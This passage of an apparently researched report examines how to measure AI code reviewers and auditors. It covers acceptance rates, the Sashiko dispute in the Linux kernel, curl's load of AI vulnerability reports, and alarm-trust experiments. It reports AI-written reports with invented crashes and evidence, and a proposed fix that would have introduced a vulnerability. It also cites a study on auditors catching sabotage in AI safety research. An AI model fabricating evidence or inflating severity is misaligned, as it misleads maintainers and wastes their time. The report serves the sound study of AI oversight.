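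A larger study of newer tools, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026), collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects on GitHub. Project members or AI agents had marked the discussion as resolved for 72.9% of Copilot's comments, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Agents had closed about 1,600 of the resolved discussions, or 4%.

In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025) studied what developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar wanted from an AI code reviewer. They interviewed seven employees, then watched ten review two real pull requests each. The assistant offered a summary and possible concerns at the start of one review, and answered only when asked in the other. Most developers preferred the review at the start, especially for large or unfamiliar changes, but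 they also raised false positives and trust as problems. The study did not measure how often developers accepted the assistant's findings, but it suggests that those who know the code well have less use for unsolicited ones, which may be one reason acceptance rates differ so much between projects.

### Why the figures disagree

| Source | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Findings that engineers marked incorrect | Under 1% |
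| Trębacz and colleagues | Comments after which the author changed the code | 46% on Codex's code, 53% on people's |
| Goldman and colleagues | Comments whose exact line changed later | 29% to 43%, by type of comment |
| Sun and colleagues | Comments whose suggestion the author carried out, as judged by a model | 0.9% to 19.2% for AI tools, 60% for people |
| Cihan and colleagues | Comments that authors labelled "Resolved" | 73.8% |
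| Cynthia and colleagues | Comments whose discussion someone marked as resolved | 55% to 73% |

The highest acceptance rates in the table are based on developers' clicks, and the lower ones on what happened to the code. Clicking takes little effort, and a team may expect people to close every discussion before merging, whatever they thought of the comment.

The "marked incorrect" measure treats no response as agreement, but developers usually don't respond. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) found that developers at Google gave explicit feedback on about 10% of the comments that its AI reviewer, AutoCommenter, made in code review and 2% of its warnings in the code editor. In the GitHub data, only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments received a reply. If Anthropic's engineers gave verdicts as rarely as Google's did in code review, then 1% of all findings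 marked incorrect would be about 10% of the findings they judged. That response rate is a guess for Anthropic, but the published figure is compatible with it.

Counting changes has the opposite fault, because a correct comment that the developer ignores or postpones counts as a failure. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 unresolved discussions in which a developer had replied. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In 112 the developer said the code was intentional, and in 67 that the comment was wrong. Others postponed the fix or accepted the fault as a trade-off. So the reviewer was clearly wrong in only about one in seven of these discussions, though developers who reply may differ from those who don't.

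Developers addressed only 60% of human reviewers' comments in the comparison by Sun and colleagues, so OpenAI's 53% is fairly close to ordinary human performance, if the two figures were counted in similar ways.

A change to the code doesn't prove that the comment was right, or even that the author fixed the fault. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject any quantity of zero or less. A reviewer points out that it accepts −3, and the author reformats the file, which alters the line in question but fixes nothing. A rule that looks for changed lines, like the one used at Atlassian, could then count the fault as resolved. A later edit rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. In Alenezi's simulated histories of small Python programs, a rule of this kind marked the fault as resolved in 73%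 of the versions that still contained it. Alenezi built those histories to study such failures and doesn't claim they are this common in real projects.

Suppose a tool raises 100 findings, and developers change the code after 53 of them, mark 1 as incorrect and ignore the other 46. The vendor can truthfully report either that developers marked 1% of findings incorrect or that 53% led to a change. By Google's definition, up to 47% of the findings were effective false positives, nearly five times the 10% it allows for checks that post comments during code review.

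The true share of wrong findings in this example would be between 1% and 47% if developers never rejected a correct finding and never changed sound code in response to a wrong one. The experience with Coverity's customers makes the first condition doubtful, and kernel developers have since questioned the second.

### What a test of known bugs leaves out

A benchmark avoids these problems by comparing the reviewer's findings with bugs that people have already confirmed. Yang, He and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, built one called CRBugBench for *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026). It has 1,000 review tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from company code. Human reviewers had pointed out some of the bugs in comments before the merge. The others surfaced after the merge, and the researchers traced each to the pull request that introduced it. The AI reviewer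 received the repository and the proposed change, but wasn't told that there was a bug. It ranked its findings by severity, and three language models then voted on whether any of the top five matched the known bug.

The best reviewer, running on Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs in the open-source projects, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. It did better on bugs that human reviewers had caught before the merge (79.6%) than on those they had missed (64.2%). Performance fell by up to 25.5% on the company code, partly because more of its bugs could not be recognised from the change alone.

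These figures measure recall, and they put almost no limit on how many findings could be false alarms. If the best reviewer reported five findings for each of the 1,000 open-source tasks, 719 of its 5,000 findings matched a known bug and the other 4,281 received no score. Its precision could be anywhere from 14%, if all of those were wrong, to nearly 100%, if all were right. Yang and colleagues reasonably did not count them as errors, because human reviewers also miss real faults. Son and colleagues counted every unlisted finding as an error.

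Apart from a few labelling mistakes, every pull request in the benchmark also has at least one bug, so the benchmark can't measure how often a reviewer objects to a sound change. The limit of five stops a reviewer from earning credit by listing fifty suspected bugs. But the benchmark doesn't penalize a reviewer for always listing five, which in daily use would mean commenting on every change. By contrast, OpenAI's reviewer leaves no comments on 64% of the pull requests that Codex writes.

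### The Linux kernel's dispute over Sashiko

Linux developers argued over the same gap between a measured recall and an unknown false-alarm rate. Sashiko is an AI system that reviews patches (proposed changes) sent to the kernel's mailing lists. Gushchin (2026) announced it on 17 March 2026 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* and reported that it had found 53% of 1,000 recent bugs, all of which human reviewers had missed. Gushchin had no such number for false positives and called measuring them "much harder". After reading the reviews by hand, Gushchin judged that Sashiko was rarely completely wrong but sometimes raised trivial points, and asked the other developers for a vetted set of clean patches to test it on.

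Two days later, Stoakes (2026), in *[PATCH v2 0/9] mm/huge_memory*, posted a clean-up of a function in the kernel's memory-management code. Andrew Morton, who decides which patches enter that part of the kernel, replied that Sashiko's review had raised questions about it. He soon announced that patches would have to wait until all of Sashiko's questions were "resolved or convincingly refuted".

Stoakes, who reviews many of these patches, objected that only about half of Sashiko's comments were right, a far lower rate than that of human reviewers in that part of the kernel. Stoakes added that the rest took serious time to decode, and that the tool could keep producing them indefinitely while the people who had to answer them were already overworked. Another developer, Pedro Falcato, found it almost insulting that a patch could go in without a review from the expert responsible for the code,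 but still had to satisfy an AI. Morton answered that a 50% hit rate was high enough to justify the time, and that merging less code with fewer bugs was a good trade.

Morton also searched for emails in which he had passed on Sashiko's reviews. Patch authors had answered 22 of them by saying that their patch needed changes and 2 by saying that it didn't. One answer was unclear, a few authors said that other code needed changing, and 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Sashiko was useful in 92% of cases if only the 24 clear answers count, and in 50% to 65% if the unanswered emails count as failures.

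Both versions count reviews, and one review can contain many questions. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) puts Morton's hit rate at about 60% and reports Stoakes's objection that the rate for individual comments must be lower. A review with one good question and four bad ones would count as a success in Morton's tally, although the patch author had to work through four false alarms. Patch authors were also replying to the person who decides whether their patch goes in, which may have made some of them more willing to agree.

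Gushchin took a position between the two, saying that authors should address the critical and high-severity questions but that requiring an answer to every question was unreasonable, partly because the model's output can change from one run to the next. Stoakes suggested a tick or a cross beside each question, so that authors could record a verdict without writing a reply. Verdicts could then be counted for individual questions, though Google's experience with AutoCommenter suggests that authors would leave most of the boxes empty.

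Two months later, kernel developers were divided over Sashiko. Kozlowski (2026), in *Stop false review statements*, complained of its false positives and misleading comments, and objected that it was adding a tag to patches that only a human reviewer may give. The next day a reply in that thread, *Re* (2026), reported that the developers of ext4, a widely used Linux file system, had decided to welcome Sashiko's reviews after a trial in which only the patch's author and the maintainer received them. They were satisfied that the false-positive rate was low enough.

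Readers of LWN, a news site about Linux development, disagreed about whether false positives have any value. pm215 (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, argued that a mistaken human reviewer at least learns something from the author's answer, whereas a tool's false positives are "pure loss". Another reader replied that a mistaken report can show where the code needs an explanatory comment. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, had learned from rejecting false positives but could see why somebody in a hurry would not appreciate that. calvinowens had also been confused by some of the solutions that Sashiko, an AI reviewer, proposed for a real fault.

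A wrong finding does more damage if the developer believes it. iabervon (2026), in *False positive identification rate*, pointed out that a convincing false positive may lead developers to change sound code and introduce a bug, although people usually assume that developers fix only real bugs and that false positives just waste time. A tool that caught half the bugs could still make the code worse if its other comments caused more bugs than it caught. Paf (2026), a Sashiko user also writing in *False positive identification rate*, thought this concern overblown, having never seen the tool confidently report a bug and be wrong. Paf found its less certain comments to be of lower quality, but said they often pointed to code that was hard to read.

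Neither of them had counted such cases, and the acceptance figures can't settle the question because they count a harmful change as a success. An author who breaks working code to satisfy Sashiko would be one of Morton's 22, and a similar change would raise OpenAI's 53% or Beko's 73.8%. AI agents that revise their own experiments may be more likely than kernel developers to make such changes, since an agent told to address every finding has little reason to dispute one.

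## What does it cost a person to check a report?

A false alarm takes up a reviewer's time even when the reviewer correctly rejects it. An expert may need hours to disprove a report that a language model can write in seconds or minutes. *RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether AI agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers. Its automated auditor goes through all the logs and saved outputs of a run in minutes, but three people had to grade 396 runs by hand to check its verdicts.

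Reviewing reports can also cost far more money than generating them. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes per finding, engineers would need 1,780 hours to review them, which the company prices at $128,000, or about 400 times the cost of the scan. The 30 minutes looks like an assumption rather than a measurement, but the true time would have to be hundreds of times shorter for the review to cost as little as the scan.

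### Time per confirmed fault

Suppose each report takes time *t* to check and a share *p* of the reports are right. Then 100 reports take 100 × *t* and contain 100 × *p* real faults, so

time per confirmed fault = time per report / precision

The auditor that Luo and colleagues tested had a precision of 12% when one project in twenty was faulty. At half an hour per report, a reviewer would spend about 4.2 hours (0.5 / 0.12) to find each real fault.

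| Precision | 10 minutes per report | 30 minutes | 1 hour | 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours | 80 hours |
| 12% | 1.4 hours | 4.2 hours | 8.3 hours | 33 hours |
| 50% | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 89% | 11 minutes | 34 minutes | 1.1 hours | 4.5 hours |

The formula uses one average time for all reports, but right and wrong ones rarely take equally long. Separating them gives

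time per confirmed fault = time to confirm a right report + time to dismiss a wrong one × (1 − *p*) / *p*

At 12% precision, there are 7.3 wrong reports for every right one. If a reviewer can dismiss each wrong report in two minutes, they spend about a quarter of an hour on wrong reports for every real fault. If each takes an hour, they spend more than seven hours. Ellis (2026) helped build Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis writes that obvious junk is quick to close, but a report that looks as if it might be real can take a skilled person an hour to rule out.

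### What happened at curl

Open-source maintainers, who look after freely available software and are often volunteers, have documented the burden of checking reports better than anyone else. The reports they receive come from strangers, some of whom want money or credit, and maintainers can't choose the strangers' tools or settings, whereas a research team auditing its own runs can choose both. The maintainers' experience is therefore better evidence of how long checking takes than of how many bad reports a research team would receive.

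The fullest record comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, which Stenberg leads. In September 2025 its security team had seven experienced maintainers and received three or four reports a week. The team could dismiss most of them quickly, but Stenberg (2025) wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that assessing a report took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven.

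Many reports in that period described vulnerabilities that an AI had invented. In one that Stenberg shows in his slides, the faulty function, the crash and the debugging session were all made up. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports turned out to be real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 fewer than 5% did.

On 1 February 2026, curl ended its bug bounty and left HackerOne, where it had received reports. It returned to HackerOne in March, without the rewards, because GitHub had not worked well enough for receiving reports. By then the invented reports had nearly stopped. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published in April, Stenberg put the confirmed share at 15–16% again and wrote that many more of the other reports described genuine bugs. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, which was already more than double the rate of previous years.

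Removing the money probably explains only part of the improvement. *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* (Catanzaro, 2026) describes the same change at GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, where most AI-written vulnerability reports were poor for most of 2025 and pretty good in 2026. This suggests that better models caused much of the improvement.

Accurate reports wore curl's maintainers out too. Stenberg (2026) recalls in *What the bliss taught us* that they felt relieved within days of refusing all vulnerability reports in July 2026. In October, about ten new reports a day arrived over a weekend and the days that followed, and Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 says he spent most of that week sorting them. His slides from the same month give "hours to days per issue" as the time needed to understand a report and decide whether it describes a vulnerability. Fixing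 a confirmed vulnerability is usually quick.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report anything below high severity in public. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, doesn't expect this to reduce the work per report, but hopes that more people will share it.

### Real bugs that hardly matter

In November, curl's maintainers worked through a batch of reports they had asked for, which makes it the closest of these cases to a team auditing its own work. Anthropic scanned curl's code with a service called OSS Scanner and sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the verdicts:

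| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real vulnerability | 5 | 11% |
| Bug, but not a vulnerability | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The scanner's precision was 11% counting only vulnerabilities in curl, and 91% counting anything that needed fixing. At an hour per report, checking takes nine hours for each vulnerability or 66 minutes for each real problem. The 11% is partly due to the maintainers having recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. Still, a review in June by an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits had a similar result. It produced 22 issues, of which curl was treating one as a confirmed vulnerability as of Stenberg's weekly email of 12 June 2026.

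About 43% of ordinary vulnerability reports earlier in 2026 described bugs that were not vulnerabilities. If another 15–16% were real vulnerabilities, as in April, roughly two in five reports were neither, though the two figures may cover different months.

The fix proposed in the completely wrong report would have replaced curl's correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability the report described. In the argument over Sashiko, iabervon warned about this kind of harmful fix.

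Many of the minor findings involve sequences of options that nobody is likely to use. Curl can't dismiss these, because the international system for numbering vulnerabilities allows appeals. If curl refuses a number to a flaw that qualifies, somebody else will assign one. Each number makes work for everybody who has to act on it.

A true but minor finding takes reviewers much less effort when it is labeled accurately. In September the security company Aisle sent curl 160 issues that it had come across while looking for vulnerabilities, and said that none of them was a vulnerability. Stenberg described most of them as genuine in his weekly email of 25 September 2026. The maintainers chose which to fix, in any order and with no deadline. The 36 bugs from OSS Scanner were also worth fixing, but they were reported as vulnerabilities, so the team had to assess each one promptly.

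At QEMU, software that lets one computer imitate another, nearly half of the open confidential issues concern parts of the code with too few maintainers. Volunteers have already sorted those issues, but Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, thinks it unlikely that anyone will look at them again.

### The same bug twice

When many people run similar tools on the same code, they find the same bugs. Linus Torvalds, who leads the Linux kernel, blamed duplicate AI reports for making the kernel's private security list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to a news headline cited in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026). A private list makes the problem worse because reporters can't see what others have already sent.

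Duplicate reports of a real fault count as correct when precision is measured, but maintainers learn about the fault only from the first one. Suppose that 12% of reports are correct and each real fault is reported twice. Then only 6% of reports reveal a new fault, and at half an hour per report, the time spent per new fault doubles to 8.3 hours. That is a worst case, because a maintainer who recognises a duplicate can close it early. But two AI-written reports of the same bug may look quite different, and then the maintainer has to understand both to see that they match.

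A research team will have few duplicate reports if it runs one auditor once, but more if it reruns the auditor after every repair, and some of those will be reworded.

### Long reports and weak claims

Bennée gives the example of a report on QEMU that runs to nearly 4,000 words and includes a test program written from scratch. Reading it at an ordinary speed takes about a quarter of an hour, before any checking. It takes a while to work out that the report makes one modest claim, that the receiving program stops if somebody tampers with the data while QEMU is moving a running virtual machine from one computer to another. Bennée found the text persuasive but could not tell whether the problem was critical, and expected that a specialist in that part of the code would have to decide.

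Length and polish used to help maintainers sort reports, because somebody who wrote a clear and detailed report had usually done careful work. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the field, argues that these signs no longer work now that anybody can generate a report in the expected format. The hard part now is finding out whether a well-made report describes a real vulnerability. One person sent QEMU 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes. The developers have had to debate how much effort to spend on such reports, since some could describe real faults.

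Catanzaro lists similar complaints about AI reports at GNOME. They are usually too long, often exaggerate how serious the problem is, and sometimes contain made-up evidence, such as a false record of what the program was doing when it crashed. A maintainer therefore can't trust the evidence in a detailed report without checking it.

Maintainers disagree about who should fix this. Curl's vulnerability disclosure policy asks people to explain the issue briefly in their own words instead of pasting in long AI explanations, and Bennée asks reporters to edit out the padding and propose a patch if possible. Catanzaro objects that reporting is a voluntary service, and argues that if a scan finds 100 security bugs in a project, rewriting the reports would be more work than everything else combined, and reporters would probably give up or publish their findings elsewhere. Research teams don't have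 this dispute, because they write the auditor's instructions and can ask for short findings.

Detail saves time when it includes something the reader can run. Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, complains that every report is now hundreds of lines long, but welcomes that many include working code that triggers the problem, which used to be a hard part of the reporter's job. Running the code can show that a bug is real. Someone still has to judge whether the bug matters, and Stenberg thinks AI models are still bad at that.

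### How better reports can mean more work

The share of curl's vulnerability reports that were confirmed recovered from under 5% to about 15%. This cut the time spent finding each vulnerability by two thirds only if a wrong report takes as long to dismiss as before. At 5% there are 19 unconfirmed reports for every confirmed one, and at 15% there are 5.7. If a typical unconfirmed report once took 10 minutes and now takes more than about 34, the maintainers spend more time on unconfirmed reports per vulnerability than they did when the reports were worse. Curl has published no such timings, but Stenberg's slides list better reports as taking more time. However, many unconfirmed reports now lead to a useful bug fix, which the invented ones never did.

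The total workload depends on how many reports arrive and how long each takes, so it can rise even when the time per fault falls. Ellis relays figures from a talk about the team that handles vulnerability reports at Microsoft. Submissions had grown tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported issue did not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. At an hour each, the 24% takes 2,400 hours a month, or about 15 engineers working full time. If the 42% applied when there were only 1,000 submissions a month, those reports took 420 hours, so the time spent on them would have grown nearly sixfold even though their share fell.

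Ellis thinks the design of the queues adds to the strain. Bugcrowd designed its queue never to turn away a real vulnerability, so every plausible report gets the benefit of the doubt and an expert's time. Ellis still believes in this principle because missing a real bug is worse than losing an hour to a false alarm. But it only works while plausible but wrong reports are rare.

Counting hours also leaves out how the work affects the people doing it. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. On projects with more than 50 contributors, maintainers ranked burnout as their top concern about AI-assisted work, while those on smaller projects worried most about code quality. Maintainers of the larger projects estimated that close to a third of the code changes they received were low quality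 or AI-generated. That estimate doesn't separate low-quality changes from AI-generated ones, and it covers proposed changes rather than bug reports. Still, the survey fits the account from curl, where the relief came from having no reports to answer, good or bad.

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) suggests judging AI bug-finding for open-source projects by the number of accepted fixes per hour of maintainers' time, instead of the number of candidate bugs per dollar. This is roughly the inverse of the time per confirmed fault, with repair time included. A scanner that doubles its output by adding trivial findings scores worse on this measure.

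### Checking audits of research

No published study seems to have timed people checking an auditor's findings on research code. The nearest figure is in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), where human auditors had 90 minutes of working time per project and two AI audits to help them. That was a preset limit for searching the whole project, so it doesn't show how long it takes to check one finding.

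The time needed to check a report probably varies widely. A reviewer can check in a minute whether a number in a table matches the log. Checking a claim that test data leaked may mean following the data through several unfamiliar scripts, whereas curl's maintainers have known their code for years. Reviewers can settle some findings only by rerunning the experiment, which takes computing time and, as Shen and colleagues found, can itself give a misleading answer. If each flagged project took the full 90 minutes to check, reviewers using an auditor with 12% precision would spend about 12 hours for each faulty project they found.

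Reading every project without an auditor may take even more time per fault. If one project in twenty is faulty and each takes half an hour to read, a reviewer who reads them all spends ten hours per fault found, compared with 4.2 hours for one who reads only the flagged projects. The gap is much wider for a precise auditor. Of the 818 numbers that Wang and colleagues had people check, 39 were invalid. At half an hour each, reading all of them would take 409 hours, or 10.5 hours per invalid number. Reading only the 35 that GPT-5.6 Sol rejected would take 17.5 hours, or 34 minutes for each of the 31 that were really invalid, but would miss the other 8.

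Auditors reduce reviewers' work only if the team would otherwise have read everything. Every flag adds work for a team that would have read nothing, as it did for curl.

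## When do reviewers check, ignore or rubber-stamp audit reports?

Reviewers spend all of those hours only if they check every flag. A reviewer can also take seconds to dismiss a flag, or to accept it and order a repair, without looking at the evidence. When the auditor reports no faults, the reviewer can read the work anyway or pass it unread. Rubber-stamping a wrong flag spoils sound work, and rubber-stamping a wrong clean report lets a fault through.

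Psychologists have studied similar choices in people who work with alarms, often in simulated aircraft. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency not to act when no alert appears. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) draws on Meyer's earlier papers and treats the two as somewhat independent and affected by different factors.

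An ideal reviewer would treat compliance (acting on flags) and reliance (trusting clean reports) separately. Compliance would depend on the auditor's precision, and reliance on the share of clean reports that are right. When one project in twenty is faulty, 12% of flags and 98% of clean reports from the auditor that Luo and colleagues tested are right, so its flags deserve a lot of doubt and its clean reports very little. If people worked this way, false alarms would damage only compliance, and missed faults would damage only reliance. Laboratory experiments support about half of that claim.

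### Answering some of the alarms

People who have heard many false alarms respond to the next one more slowly or not at all. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect, and the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote a book about it in the 1980s. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), 138 undergraduates worked on a demanding manual task while alarms went off, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students answered alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true, which is called probability matching. The other 10% used an all-or-none strategy.

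Answering alarms only as often as they are true is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 75% of them makes the right choice on 62.5% of alarms (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), while a person who answers every alarm is right on 75%. The first person also ignores a quarter of the true alarms.

The loss is much larger when an auditor has low precision. A reviewer who matched their checking rate to a precision of 12% would check 12% of the flags and, if they picked at random, 12% of the real faults among them. Luo and colleagues' auditor flags 78% of faulty projects, so a reviewer would check only about 9% of the faulty projects. This figure is calculated rather than observed, and it is probably too low, because each finding comes with text that helps reviewers pick the plausible ones.

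Matching describes people who keep answering at a steady rate, but developers can also abandon a tool altogether. Shape of Code's *Two models of developer response to false positive warnings* (2010), a post on a software-engineering blog, works out when that might happen. In one model, a developer adds a point for each correct warning, subtracts one for each false warning, and quits if the total ever goes below zero. If a quarter of the warnings are false, the developer has about a two-thirds chance of reading the whole list. The post puts the chance at one half, but the formula it uses, from the ballot theorem, applies to a developer who quits as soon as the total falls back to zero. Under either rule, nearly all developers quit a long list if half or more of its warnings are false.

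The other model has a developer who quits after several false warnings in a row. If three are enough to make the developer quit, an auditor with 12% precision has a 68% chance of causing this with its first three flags. The chance is one in eight at 50% precision and about one in 750 at 89%. Neither model is based on data, but both fit the experience of Coverity's makers that the first few reports determine whether developers keep using a tool.

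Shape of Code also discusses companies that require developers to respond to every warning. A developer there who has lost confidence in the tool can't stop responding, and suddenly marking every warning "false" would look suspicious. The post raises the possibility that such developers occasionally skip reading a batch of warnings. If they do, the records would show verdicts on findings that nobody had read. Any research group that requires reviewers to close each finding before a result is released should expect some verdicts of this kind.

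### False alarms against misses

The most direct test of the distinction between compliance and reliance is *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006). In the experiment, 32 paid students used a joystick to keep a drifting target under control while watching a gauge, and pressed a key when its reading left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, so checking it took some mental arithmetic. Each student did 80 trials of 30 seconds, half of which contained a failure.

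One group of students had no aid. The other three had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. One group's aid was perfect, another's raised false alarms, and the third's missed failures. Both imperfect aids were right on 48 of the 80 trials (60%), and the researchers told the students which kind of error their aid would make.

| Group | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Sensitivity (higher is better) | Seconds to report a failure |
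|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | – | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 |
| Perfect aid | 40 | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 |
| Aid that raised false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 2.04 | 1.91 |
| Aid that missed failures | 8 | 0 | 32 | 2.61 | 0.88 |

Sensitivity measures how well the students could tell failures from normal trials. The group whose aid gave false alarms was clearly slower and less accurate than the group with no aid. The group whose aid missed failures did not differ significantly from the unaided group in speed or accuracy.

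The results for misses matched the theory's predictions. The aid that missed some failures was always right when it sounded, and the students responded in 0.37 seconds, as fast as those with the perfect aid. They didn't assume that silence meant there was no failure, and they caught 95% of the failures the aid missed, though they steered somewhat worse.

False alarms damaged both responses. The students in that group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, presumably because they looked at the gauge first, and they still went along with 35% of the false alarms. More surprisingly, they steered badly even before any alarm had sounded, although their aid never missed a failure and they could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. Their average steering error in those periods was 243, compared with 182 for the group with misses and between 98 and 131 for the groups with a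 perfect aid or none.

Dixon and colleagues suggest several reasons. Frequent alarms may be distracting. False alarms are also easier to notice than misses, so they may convince people that the aid is bad in general. Or the students may have been watching the gauge to prepare for the next alarm, which came in 72 of the 80 trials. The poor steering would then reflect preparation more than distrust, though the researchers doubt this because the extra looking didn't make anyone faster. There were only eight students in each group, one of whom the researchers dropped, and the difference in steering between the two imperfect aids was not significant. The finding that false alarms affect both responses fits earlier experiments with simulated unmanned aircraft, which were too small to settle the question.

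One experiment suggests that distrust also spreads from one part of a system to another. Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 people track a target while monitoring two gauges, each with its own aid. One aid was more reliable than the other, but the participants formed a single impression of the whole system instead of judging each aid separately. If reviewers do the same, an auditor's least reliable category of finding will lower their trust in its most reliable one. Luo and colleagues' detector for unfair benchmarks raised nearly twice as many false alarms as their leakage detector, so a reviewer who saw the first detector's mistakes might start ignoring reports of leakage.

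Some evidence suggests that false alarms are not always worse than misses. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that most of the studies that found them worse used difficult detection tasks. In one experiment where both kinds of error were easy to see, they damaged trust about equally. The paper also cites a fault-detection study in which the AI missed the real fault and highlighted a harmless area in the same case. Together, the two errors did more harm than they did separately. An audit makes both errors when it flags a faulty project for the wrong reason, as Dong's auditor occasionally did. A reviewer who disproves the stated reason may well pass the project.

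### Is an aid below 70% worse than none?

Designers of alarms often quote the estimate that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The estimate comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that review and then repeats it with a better method.

Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies. They scored each by whether people did significantly better or worse with an automated aid, and fitted a line to the scores against the aid's reliability. The line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor hurt, at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. Rein and colleagues dropped studies without a proper comparison, added three others, and used effect sizes instead of significance-based scores. With 34 comparisons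 from 12 studies, they found a crossing point of 65%, with a wider interval of 39% to 72%.

Even that range depends heavily on 2 of the 12 studies, the only ones that found an aid made people worse. Without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and one is Dixon and colleagues' experiment with the gauge.

The figure is also easy to misapply to auditors, because reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right, including those where it correctly flags nothing. If one project in twenty is faulty, a program that never flagged anything would be 95% reliable. Luo and colleagues' auditor would be 70% reliable, which puts it exactly at the threshold even though most of its flags would be wrong.

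In both air traffic control and audits of long experiment runs, an alarm system's measured performance can depend on how many correct silences are counted, meaning cases where it rightly raised no alarm. Rein and colleagues asked whether Conflict Probe, a program that predicts when two aircraft will come too close, was good enough to show to more controllers. It passed the threshold if they counted a generous number of uneventful aircraft pairs as correct silences, and failed if they counted none.

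Rein and colleagues found no reliable link between an aid's precision, the share of its alarms that are true, and whether it helped, though precision is the more natural measure for a reviewer to use. In one study they compiled, an artificial visual search task, an aid found 75% of the targets and wrongly marked 25% of the other items. Only 23% of its alarms were true, which is close to the figure for Luo and colleagues' auditor when one project in ten is faulty, yet people did much better with the aid than without it. In the gauge experiment, which they also compiled, 56% of the false-alarm-prone aid's alarms were true, and people did much worse.

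The people in the search task had nothing else to do, whereas those with the gauge were also steering. Looking at a marked item is also probably quicker than doing arithmetic on a badly designed gauge. So an aid with many false alarms can still help people who have time and can check its alarms quickly. This is an inference from two experiments.

More reliable aids help. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that people detected signals better with an aid that was right 85% or 96% of the time. They also cite recent studies in which people with an aid did much worse than they could have if they had used it properly.

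### Checking as a separate choice

A person who agrees with an alarm may or may not have checked it first. *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation (Schuler, 2024), separated these cases by combining earlier experiments in which people could consult further information before deciding. People more often accepted alarms without checking when a larger share of the alarms was true (regression coefficient 0.74), and they more often accepted silences without checking when a larger share of the silences was true (0.89). They checked less as the aid improved. The decline was steeper for silences than for alarms, though that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

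In Schuler's experiments, participants adjusted separately to alarms and to silences, a result closer to the original theory than those of Dixon and colleagues. They also deliberately gave up some accuracy to spend more attention on a second task, so a reviewer who checks less may be using their time sensibly. Participants who were told how likely the aid was to be right adjusted slightly faster than those who had to find out for themselves.

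### How far an audit resembles a cockpit

Like these participants, reviewers use an imperfect aid, have other work waiting, and can usually look at the raw evidence. But a check in the gauge experiment took a second or two, while checking a finding can take an hour, so a reviewer has a much stronger reason to skip the check. Half of the trials also contained a failure, which is far more than most audits for leakage would find.

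The biggest difference between the students' task and a reviewer's is feedback. After every trial, the students' screen flashed green or red to show whether they had been right, so they could learn how much to trust the aid. A reviewer who dismisses a finding seldom learns whether it was correct, because a missed fault stays hidden unless somebody later finds it. A reviewer's first impression of an auditor, good or bad, could therefore last much longer than a student's impression of a gauge.

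An alarm is also only a sound, while an audit finding contains an argument and often a line number. This detail helps reviewers spot silly flags quickly, but it can also persuade them to accept wrong ones. Because these differences could make mistakes either more or less common, the laboratory results are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes reviewers will make than to how often they will make them.

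### Developers with a model's review in front of them

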